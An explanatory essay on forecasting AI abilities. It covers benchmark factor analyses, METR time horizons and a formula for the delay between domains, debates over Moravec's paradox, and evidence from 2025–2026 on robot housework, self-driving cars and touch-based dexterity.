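Newer and larger language models are better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren for a similar reason, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch warns that the range of release dates and training computation in the sample strongly affects these figures.

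Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated how much of the correlation between models' scores on different tasks comes from model size. Using public leaderboard results on 19 reasoning and language tasks, Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of it. Some of the rest could still come from training resources, since two models of equal size may have learned from very different amounts of data.

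In a standard factor analysis of the same tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes the size of the AI models and allows for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%, found two large factors instead, at 41% and 36%. The first was strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects, and the second in tasks that require several steps of reasoning or recognizing sarcasm. Kearns attributes the single dominant factor to size. But an analysis that allowed for the flattening and left out size gave almost the same split, so the treatment of very high and very low scores seems to matter more. Either way, the single factor depends on a technical choice that has little to do with what AI models can do.

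Epoch's analyst described two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. The analyst took Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that training might carry over to other tasks.

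For abilities that developers are paying to improve, the two worlds give similar forecasts while the funding lasts. The forecasts differ for abilities that nobody is training. As a model's coding improved, it would also gain some skill at managing a ward in the deep world, but it might not in the contingent world. The factor studies can't settle this because their tests are nearly all text and code, with a few involving images or video. A common factor among those tests isn't evidence about an ability that none of them measures. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

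### The comparison with human intelligence

In people, the first factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores, according to Krakauer. The higher figures for AI don't mean models have a more general intelligence than people do. Psychologists test people from a natural population, whereas each AI model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on known benchmarks. All of this raises the correlations between test scores.

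Other evidence supports general intelligence in humans. General factors from separately built sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and the general factor predicts performance at work and in education. Psychologists still disagree about what this factor is. Some think it is a single capacity, while others think the tests correlate because each draws on an overlapping selection of many smaller processes. The second view resembles Epoch's contingent world, except that the overlap occurs naturally.

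Factor analysis is about how people differ, so it leaves out anything that nearly everyone can do. Someone who does brilliantly on a mathematics test can almost certainly also find the kettle, recognise an angry customer and remember yesterday's conversation. Correlations among human test scores don't show that a model with the same marks can do those things. In The Yale Review, Mitchell makes the related point that tests designed for people rely on the test-taker not having memorised large portions of the internet.

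*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking of people and models can fit both results. The lab therefore rated each person or model on four abilities, which it called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). This version was much better than a single index at predicting scores that the lab had held back.

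At the end of August 2026, the lab estimated that models were above every human group in science, including committees of experts. On long practical tasks, the best models had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, whom the lab expected them to overtake in 2027 and 2028. These estimates predate the models released that autumn. They are also fragile, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and the lab had to make assumptions in advance, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of its ten runs placed people differently and moved some dates by years. The finding of opposite strengths is clear in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

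### Time horizons outside software

An index can show that models are better at some tasks than others, but it can't express the gap in meaningful units. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) instead measured ability by the length of tasks models can complete. METR estimated how long people need for the tasks in existing benchmarks, then calculated time horizons from models' published scores. The results are now out of date, but few other measurements cover such different kinds of task.

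On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were therefore not unusual among intellectual tasks. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months.

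Part of the gap in computer use came from poor mouse control. The developers of OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks. The tasks were not hard for people, who took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. The best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40% of the tasks.

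METR's figures are rough. For several benchmarks, it had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It measured driving by a different method. Questions about longer videos were hardly any harder than questions about shorter ones, so a time horizon made little sense for them.

METR's November 2026 update also tested judgement by including some open-ended tasks alongside the checkable ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same generation of models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on checkable tasks. Two tasks can't give a growth rate, though, and without one it is hard to say whether judgement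 is months or many years behind.

### From a gap to a delay

A 100-fold gap sounds enormous, but exponential growth closes it quickly. If time horizons in two domains both double every $T$ months, and one is $k$ times shorter than the other, the weaker domain reaches any given level later by

$$\text{delay} = T \times \log_2 k$$

A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. At METR's current rate for software, one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay is 19 to 24 months however far ahead one looks.

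Suppose instead that the weaker domain doubles every $S$ months. To reach the level that the leading domain will have $t$ months from now, it needs $\log_2 k + t/T$ doublings, each taking $S$ months. Subtracting $t$ gives

$$\text{delay} = S\log_2 k + t\left(\frac{S}{T} - 1\right)$$

The second term grows with $t$ whenever $S$ is larger than $T$. For a 40-fold gap today and a leading domain that doubles every 3.6 months, the delays in months are:

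| Weaker domain doubles every | To match the leader's level today | To match its level in one year | To match its level in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 3.6 months | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 7.2 months | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| 20 months | 106 | 161 | 216 |

The last row uses METR's doubling time for self-driving, which comes from a single company's product, so it is an illustration and not a forecast for physical work. The result doesn't depend on that figure, though. A domain that is level with software today but doubles half as fast will take four years to reach the level software reaches in two, a delay of 24 months. A 100-fold gap with equal growth produces the same delay. For forecasts more than a year or two ahead, a weak ability's rate of improvement is therefore more useful to know than its current level.

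The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose across software tasks between two and 30 minutes long. In METR's 2025 figures, the time horizon for computer use is about two minutes, at the start of that range. If difficulty also hardly rises over that range in computer use, models could get from two minutes to 30 much sooner than the 14 months the formula gives, and progress would then slow.

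Growth rates outside software and mathematics are hard to find. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI scales its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering to match its general index, so they can't be used to tell whether AI is improving at the same rate in both fields. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. If it doesn't, AI has been falling further behind on those tasks since 2024. METR had too few domains with short time horizons to tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate, and it had almost no data on the main skills of managers and nurses.

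## Does Moravec's paradox tell us which abilities will come last?

Forecasters who want to predict when robots will be able to do plumbing have no trend to extend, because METR measured hardly any domains in which AI is still weak. Moravec's paradox is the best-known rule of thumb for such cases. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers can fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old. Others have since turned this remark into a forecast that AI will acquire the abilities people find easy last.

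In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell describes the opposite belief, that things that are easy for people are easy for AI, as a fallacy that has misled AI researchers from the start. One of her examples is a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

### The evolutionary argument

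Moravec explained the pattern by evolution, in four steps:

- Perception and movement have been evolving for up to a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
- Natural selection keeps improvements, so brains do their old jobs extremely well and their new ones clumsily.
- People judge difficulty by effort. Seeing feels easy because brains are so good at it, and long division feels hard because they are so bad at it.
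- An engineer who wants to equal a person therefore has far more to match in seeing and moving than in reasoning.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put numbers on the contrast. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching all of it takes about $10^{14}$ instructions a second. Moravec estimated that people perform less than one instruction a second when they calculate deliberately. These estimates are rough, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the figure for the brain had risen a hundredfold since 1974.

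Moravec also compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and chess in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which the water would cover within about 50 years. Moravec blamed the delay on hardware, since most AI researchers from 1960 to 1990 had used computers that ran about a million instructions a second. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, disagreed about the cause. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power.

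The evolutionary account still has supporters. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) extends it, arguing that people are specialists in survival who seem general only because they define generality by human abilities.

### Which tasks get counted?

By January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had looked for the evidence behind the paradox. He reported in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. The result depends on which tasks go into the sample, and there are four kinds:

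| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing noughts and crosses | Playing football, folding clothes |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web, multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting share prices, picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Narayanan argues that AI researchers mostly ignore two of these boxes. Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and AI every day, and few serious researchers work on tasks that seem hopeless for both. Researchers are interested in football because people prove it can be done, and in web search because it is so useful. If there were 100 tasks in each box, knowing that a task was easy for people wouldn't help us predict whether it was easy for AI. But if we leave out the two boring boxes, every task that is easy for people is hard for AI. Narayanan concludes that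 the paradox describes what researchers find worth working on, and that we can't use it to predict what AI will learn next.

This objection is strong against the paradox as a law about all tasks, but weaker against the way forecasters use it. They want to know when AI will do what people can already do, and hardly anyone can reliably predict share prices, so leaving that task out is reasonable. The tasks that are easy for both people and computers are more of a problem, because there are now more of them. Fluent English conversation, for example, was hard for computers in 1988 and is easy for them now. An earlier post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, drew the more modest conclusion that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned but not opposite.

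Within a single kind of task, the problems that people find harder tend to be harder for AI too. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard people and three AI models found the same puzzles, which included mazes, sudoku and Minesweeper. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, about as high as the models' correlations with one another. Some of the individual figures are very uncertain (GPT's correlation with people on sudoku could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.58), and none of the puzzles is physical. METR likewise found that programming problems that take people longer are harder for AI. However, an OpenAI model's success on freelance coding jobs had no significant correlation with what the jobs paid. If the paradox holds at all, it holds between kinds of task, such as mathematics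 and plumbing, so a forecaster shouldn't use it to rank two mathematics problems.

### Reasoning was hard and some of vision was not

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning was ever easy for AI. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which used explicit rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains, where the rules are complete, and failed elsewhere. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the hard skills. Moravec accepted that reasoning rests on older abilities, and Narayanan suggests that it can't be learned without them. If so, the fact that reasoning evolved recently is little evidence of how hard it is to copy.

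Narayanan also calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. That claim no longer holds for mathematics, where models have solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. But mathematical proof is about as closed as a domain can be, so these results don't undermine the distinction between closed and open domains. That distinction is separate from the one between old and new skills, since chess is closed and legal argument is open, but both are evolutionarily recent.

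Computer vision is the best counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) sharply improved object recognition around 2012. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s but lacked the graphics chips to run them. If evolutionary age set the order, AI should have solved Olympiad mathematics problems before it could recognise objects, but object recognition came more than a decade earlier.

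Moravec's argument about hardware explains progress in machine vision better than his argument about evolution, because vision improved when the computing power arrived. The hardware argument doesn't explain skilled handling well. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1% of the training computation of leading models in other fields, so a shortage of computation doesn't seem to be holding them back. McCarthy's doubts about ideas may apply there, or developers may have lacked the data to make larger models worthwhile. Recognising objects in photographs is also only part of sight, since a robot has to see how far a sock has stretched and where its own fingers are.

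### A better version of the argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) accepted that an ability's evolutionary age alone doesn't predict how late AI will acquire it. Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil instead based the argument on what researchers know about brains.

A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take some 100 terabytes to store. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, so evolution can't have specified each connection. It must have shaped the brain's general layout and the way it learns. Erdil then compares brains with AI models. One high-end AI chip roughly matches a brain's processing power, and leading models train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. If they still do worse at some task, the brain must have a better method for it.

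Those better methods should exist where a skill is old and being better at it greatly improved survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't, because an animal gains little from being articulate among others that are not. Abundant data can make up for a worse method, so Erdil expects AI to master a task early if evolution did little to optimise it and developers have many examples.

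Nobody can observe how strongly evolution has optimized a skill, and inferring it from AI's failures would be circular. Erdil instead looks at how much people differ. Evolution has left everyone with a similar metabolism, but some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others. The bigger the gap between the best people and the median after equal practice, the sooner AI should automate the skill. Erdil therefore expected early automation of abstract science, software engineering, writing and digital art, and large gains in managers' productivity. The work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists would not be especially safe, since work done in person isn't necessarily manual.

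The forecasts for mathematics and software have turned out well. But models were already improving quickly at both when Erdil wrote, so extending the trend would have given the same answer. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives a better argument for the method behind these forecasts. Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities included neither programming nor mathematics, so anyone extrapolating from it would have missed both. Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide once AI has some competence at a task.

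The rule about human differences is hard to apply. The best footballers are much better than the median adult, which seems to imply that AI will master football early, yet football is very hard for robots. Erdil could reply that professionals have practised far more, but for most skills, nobody knows how people would compare after equal practice.

The argument from the genome can also count against Erdil's account, because if evolution mostly produced a way of learning, people should have an advantage in new subjects as well as old ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly observes that a learning method "designed" for hunting on the savanna also works for string theory. Erdil's account holds only if the brain's advantages are at least partly specific to the senses and muscles. That is plausible, since eyes and hands are specialised, but Erdil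 doesn't establish it.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's theory to about 19,000 tasks in American jobs. Three AI models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much unwritten knowledge it needs and how much better the brain's methods are than AI's. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. The most exposed occupation was online merchant, which is similar to the shopkeeper's job that looked so hard to automate at the start. Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one, but both consist of ratings, so they don't show whether the theory's predictions are right.

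### Age, data or checking?

Two other rules compete with evolutionary age as predictors of the order in which AI gains abilities. One is that AI first learns the tasks for which there is the most data. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reinterprets the paradox this way in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), arguing that people write a great deal about mathematics but almost nothing about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a leading vision-language model. The largest set of robot data then reported covered about one year.

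The other rule is that AI first learns the tasks whose solutions a computer can check. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a task is easy to train for if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and if a computer can judge many solutions at once, accurately and within seconds, and rank them by quality. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this kind of verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what AI will learn, and adds that the system must be able to start over and make many attempts.

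Applied to five tasks, the three rules give roughly these answers:

| Task | Evolutionary age | Amount of data | Automatic checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early: a recent skill | Fairly early: many textbooks, fewer records of research | Early: software can check proofs |
| Driving | Late: depends on sight and quick reactions | Early: cars can record every journey | Middling: crashes are obvious but rare, and nobody can replay a real road |
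| Folding laundry | Late: depends on sight and touch | Late, until someone collects the data | Middling: a camera could judge the result, but each attempt is slow |
| Negotiation | Late for Moravec, perhaps earlier for Erdil | Middling: much advice, few complete records | Early for a single price, late for a long relationship |
| Research planning | Early: abstract and recent | Late: researchers rarely record the options they rejected | Late: a plan may take years to prove itself |

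AI's success at mathematics is poor evidence for any one of these rules, because all three predicted it. The other tasks are more informative.

The history of self-driving cars supports the rule based on age over the one based on data. Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, yet the roboticist Benjie Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Comparing these cars with chatbots isn't quite fair, though, because a car has to be far more reliable before anyone will sell it. Part of the delay may be due to how serious a car's mistakes can be, which none of the rules takes into account.

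Walking robots suggest that the supply of training data matters more than how long ago an ability evolved. Moravec put locomotion among the abilities machines would master last, and legs are older than hands, so if age decided the order, walking should be harder to automate than handling objects. Walking became manageable first because developers could generate the data in simulation. Goldberg reports that simulated practice works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but often fails for handling objects, where tiny errors about friction and contact are enough to make a robot drop a glass.

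Results on housework support the same conclusion. Physical Intelligence trained its robot model on a set of household challenges that Holson had designed to be hard, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a comparison model with no earlier robot training never succeeded. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and cut that estimate to at least six. Physical Intelligence sells this approach and chose which results to publish, and Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table or sock. Even so, after a few hours of demonstrations, the model could partly perform a skill that had looked hard for evolutionary reasons.

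The three rules disagree most about research planning, which should come early according to evolutionary age but late according to the other two. The little evidence so far goes against the evolutionary-age rule, since models failed METR's test of designing useful AI evaluations.

The amount of data and the ease of checking answers are also imperfect guides to which abilities will come last. Share prices are still very hard to predict, despite decades of records and a daily test of every prediction. Wei's rule allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but a forecaster often doesn't know in advance which those are. Models also learned to write fluently from large amounts of text before anyone had an automatic check for good prose. A learning method that needed far fewer examples, which Forethought thinks AI might invent, would make the amount of data a much poorer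 guide.

### What a forecaster can take from it

The paradox gives a reasonable first guess about physical skills. An AI's success at mathematics or programming is little reason to expect a robot that can fit a pipe, because text contains almost no information about the touch and muscle control that plumbers rely on. On this point, the paradox supports critics who say forecasters mistake problem-solving for the whole of intelligence.

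Moravec's paradox does not support those critics on judgement. Planning research and running a company are recent, abstract activities at which people differ greatly, so by Moravec's reasoning AI should acquire these abilities early. If they lag, the more likely reasons are slow feedback and a lack of records. It is unclear what the paradox implies for social competence, because Moravec and Erdil disagree about how strongly evolution has shaped it.

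The paradox also doesn't tell us when abilities will arrive. The delay between two abilities depends on the current gap between them and how fast each is improving, and evolutionary history doesn't determine any of these. Erdil calls the whole picture speculative and recommends using it as one signal among many. Narayanan thinks that even good predictions of new abilities matter less than people suppose, because new technologies spread slowly. The number of hours of varied robot data, and how fast it is growing, would be more useful for estimating when robot plumbers will arrive than a ranking of skills by evolutionary age.

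## How far behind are AI systems at physical work?

By late 2026, the best robots could finish a few household chores a little over half the time in homes they had never entered, while language models were completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. Robots that repeat one job in one place are common, and factories had about five million of them in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Robots find it much harder to cope with new rooms and unfamiliar objects, which *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

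### From camera images to movements

Most leading robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a network that can already interpret images and text, then train it to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's version, which works in a loop:

- Cameras supply images, the joints report their positions, and a person or another model gives an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
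- A network with about 4 billion parameters interprets the images and the instruction.
- A smaller network turns the result into a short series of movements.
- The robot carries out some of those movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big]$$

- $a_{t:t+H}$ is what the robot in a recording did over the next $H$ steps.
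- $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent images and joint positions.
- $C_t$ is the instruction, with any other information about the task.
- $\pi_{\theta}$ is the probability that the network gives to those movements, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the recordings.

The network therefore learns mainly by imitation. Many recordings come from people steering robots by remote control, but Ai and colleagues also used videos of people, robots' own attempts and failures. A network trained on this mixture would normally average good and bad technique, so the team labelled each recording for speed, quality and mistakes. This lets a user ask for a fast, high-quality attempt.

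Simulation and trial-and-error learning are more useful for balance. The robotics company Figure trained the balance layer of its humanoid robots in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. Figure's *Helix* describes the original design, in which a slow network handled goals while a fast one issued movement commands 200 times a second.

General-purpose language models are too slow for that kind of control. When Anthropic tested them on simulated robots, it paused the simulation while the models worked out each move. Anthropic also tested less direct methods, in which the model writes a control program or supervises the training of a separate network. Skill at programming could therefore speed up robotics even if it doesn't give a model any physical skill.

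### Tests and demonstrations in 2026

Figure's September test of its Helix 2.5 model is the most informative measurement of how well robots do housework in unfamiliar places. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, partially completed chores earned no credit, so the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. A trial also counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere.

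Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿 (ifanr) in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If each chore independently had that chance of success, a robot would complete all three in a row less than one time in five. The robot was also slow at some chores, taking over five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, though it tidied a room in about a minute and a half, according to 智东西 (Zhidx) in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

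Success rates are higher in more controlled conditions. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on a standard set of simulated tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) and *LM-X* (2026) report tests on real robots, with only 10 or 20 trials per task.

| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *TurboVLA* | 40 simulated handling tasks | 97.6% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Short, familiar tasks with one real arm | 92.5% |
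| *LM-X* | Five tasks on two real robots, after training on each task | 80–85% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Real tasks that need two arms | 72% |
| Helix 2.5 | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The robots and tasks differ, so the table doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar surroundings alone. Small changes can still cause problems. Microsoft's *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* tests robots on a rearrangeable box of buttons, switches and knobs, and reports that robot models need to get much better at recognising how such everyday controls work. Simpler models do far worse than those in the table. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT, an older imitation method, succeeded in 18% of trials on familiar tasks and 8% on unfamiliar ones.

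Company videos are much weaker evidence than any of these tests. In March 2026 Figure released a video of an earlier model tidying a living room, which eWeek covered in *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* presents a similar success and attributes it to "just new data". A video shows that a robot completed a task at least once, in conditions the company chose, but it gives no failure rate. The 30-home test does, although Figure chose the chores and ran the test itself.

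Robots can work at scale in factories because the surroundings change so little. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's 5G coverage. These figures don't include how often a person had to step in.

Commercial use outside factories is still small. The delivery-robot company Robot.com had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids working for about a dozen customers in June, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human operator for difficult chores. Physical Intelligence offers customers a general model that they can adapt with their own data, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Dina (2026) reported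 in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company had no revenue by late October, although it was in talks that would value it at about $20 billion.

### What has changed since 2025?

In October 2025, the AI testing company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, a test in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and had to help "pass the butter". The models chose from simple actions such as driving, turning, taking photos and sending messages, so they needed no dexterity. The best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people given the same controls. Andon Labs noted that its robot could solve maths problems that no one at the company could solve, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office.

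In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores, and the winner scored only about 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

These tests differ too much to show a trend. Figure's comparison of its own models is better evidence of progress. Helix 2.5 did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the previous model, Helix 02, did at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and it needed half as much data on the chores themselves.

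The robots have become better at working in new places, but the jobs they do are still short. A person would probably need only a minute or two for each of Figure's chores, so with a 56% success rate, the robots probably have a time horizon of about that length. METR's 27 hours for software is roughly 800 times longer, or almost ten doublings. Robots would reach 27 hours in about three years if their time horizons doubled as fast as those in software, but nobody has measured how fast robots' time horizons are growing.

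### Self-driving took more than a decade

Self-driving cars have the longest record of any robot designed for unpredictable public places. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a paid driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after its first tests on public roads. By September 2026 it operated in 13 US metropolitan areas, and Bloomberg's estimates for each city add up to at least 3,600 cars (both reported in Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

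Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from Waymo's reports to California's regulator that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo reported 201 collisions between July and September, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so this rate isn't comparable with figures for human drivers based on police reports.

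Waymo's remote staff still assisted stopped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, and the rate didn't fall between the second and third quarters. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, 17 years after the first road tests, and restored access gradually from the end of July.

An equally long delay would put the first widely available home robots in the late 2030s, but the comparison is loose. Home robots could arrive sooner because their mistakes are usually less dangerous and because developers now have learning methods that didn't exist in 2009. They could also take longer, because they have to handle objects, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them.

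### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that most companies are collecting the wrong data for robots to learn that kind of handling. He accepts that learning from huge numbers of examples transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but says that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design based on animal vision. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to preserve language.

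Brooks argues that nobody has comparable technology for capturing, storing and replaying touch. Yet people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

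Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train humanoids largely on videos of people, which don't record what the people's hands felt. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most learn which movement to make in response to the latest sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, either. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the problem was only a few years from being solved. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers.

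The match experiment supports part of the argument. Touch made the woman much faster, but she eventually lit the match without it, and a robot that took four times as long as a person might still be worth buying. However, she had learned to handle matches when she had full feeling in her fingers, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could learn the skill from video alone.

### Can more data make up for missing touch?

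Figure replies to critics like Brooks that video works if there is enough of it. *Project Go-Big* set out the plan, and Helix 2.5 was its largest test. Figure trained two versions of the model on the same data about the three chores, but first trained one of them on Index, its collection of human behaviour. That version succeeded 56% of the time, and the other 9%. Figure also reports that performance improves predictably as Index grows, much as language models improve with more text.

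Index gains about 35 minutes of recorded human experience every second, according to Tencent Technology, which would come to about 2,100 years of recordings a year. At that rate, Figure would need almost 50 years to match the 100,000 years that Goldberg estimated for a leading vision-language model's training data. Recordings of people are also less directly useful to a robot than recordings of robots.

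Other roboticists said the model doesn't really generalise, as 极客公园 (GeekPark) reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is too strong if it means generalising to new homes, since Figure tested the model in new homes. But the test included only chores the robot had trained on. The test is also weak evidence against Brooks, because the chores needed little dexterity. Benjie Holson, whose analysis Brooks quotes, had pointed out that a robot can fold towels just by opening and closing its hands, with errors of one to three centimetres.

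Physical Intelligence has better evidence against Brooks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can peel vegetables and use an espresso machine without extra training for those tasks. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot with no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. An earlier Physical Intelligence model succeeded about half the time at Holson's household challenges, a few months after Brooks had cited them as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. These are the company's own results, though, and a robot that succeeds about half the time is far from dependable.

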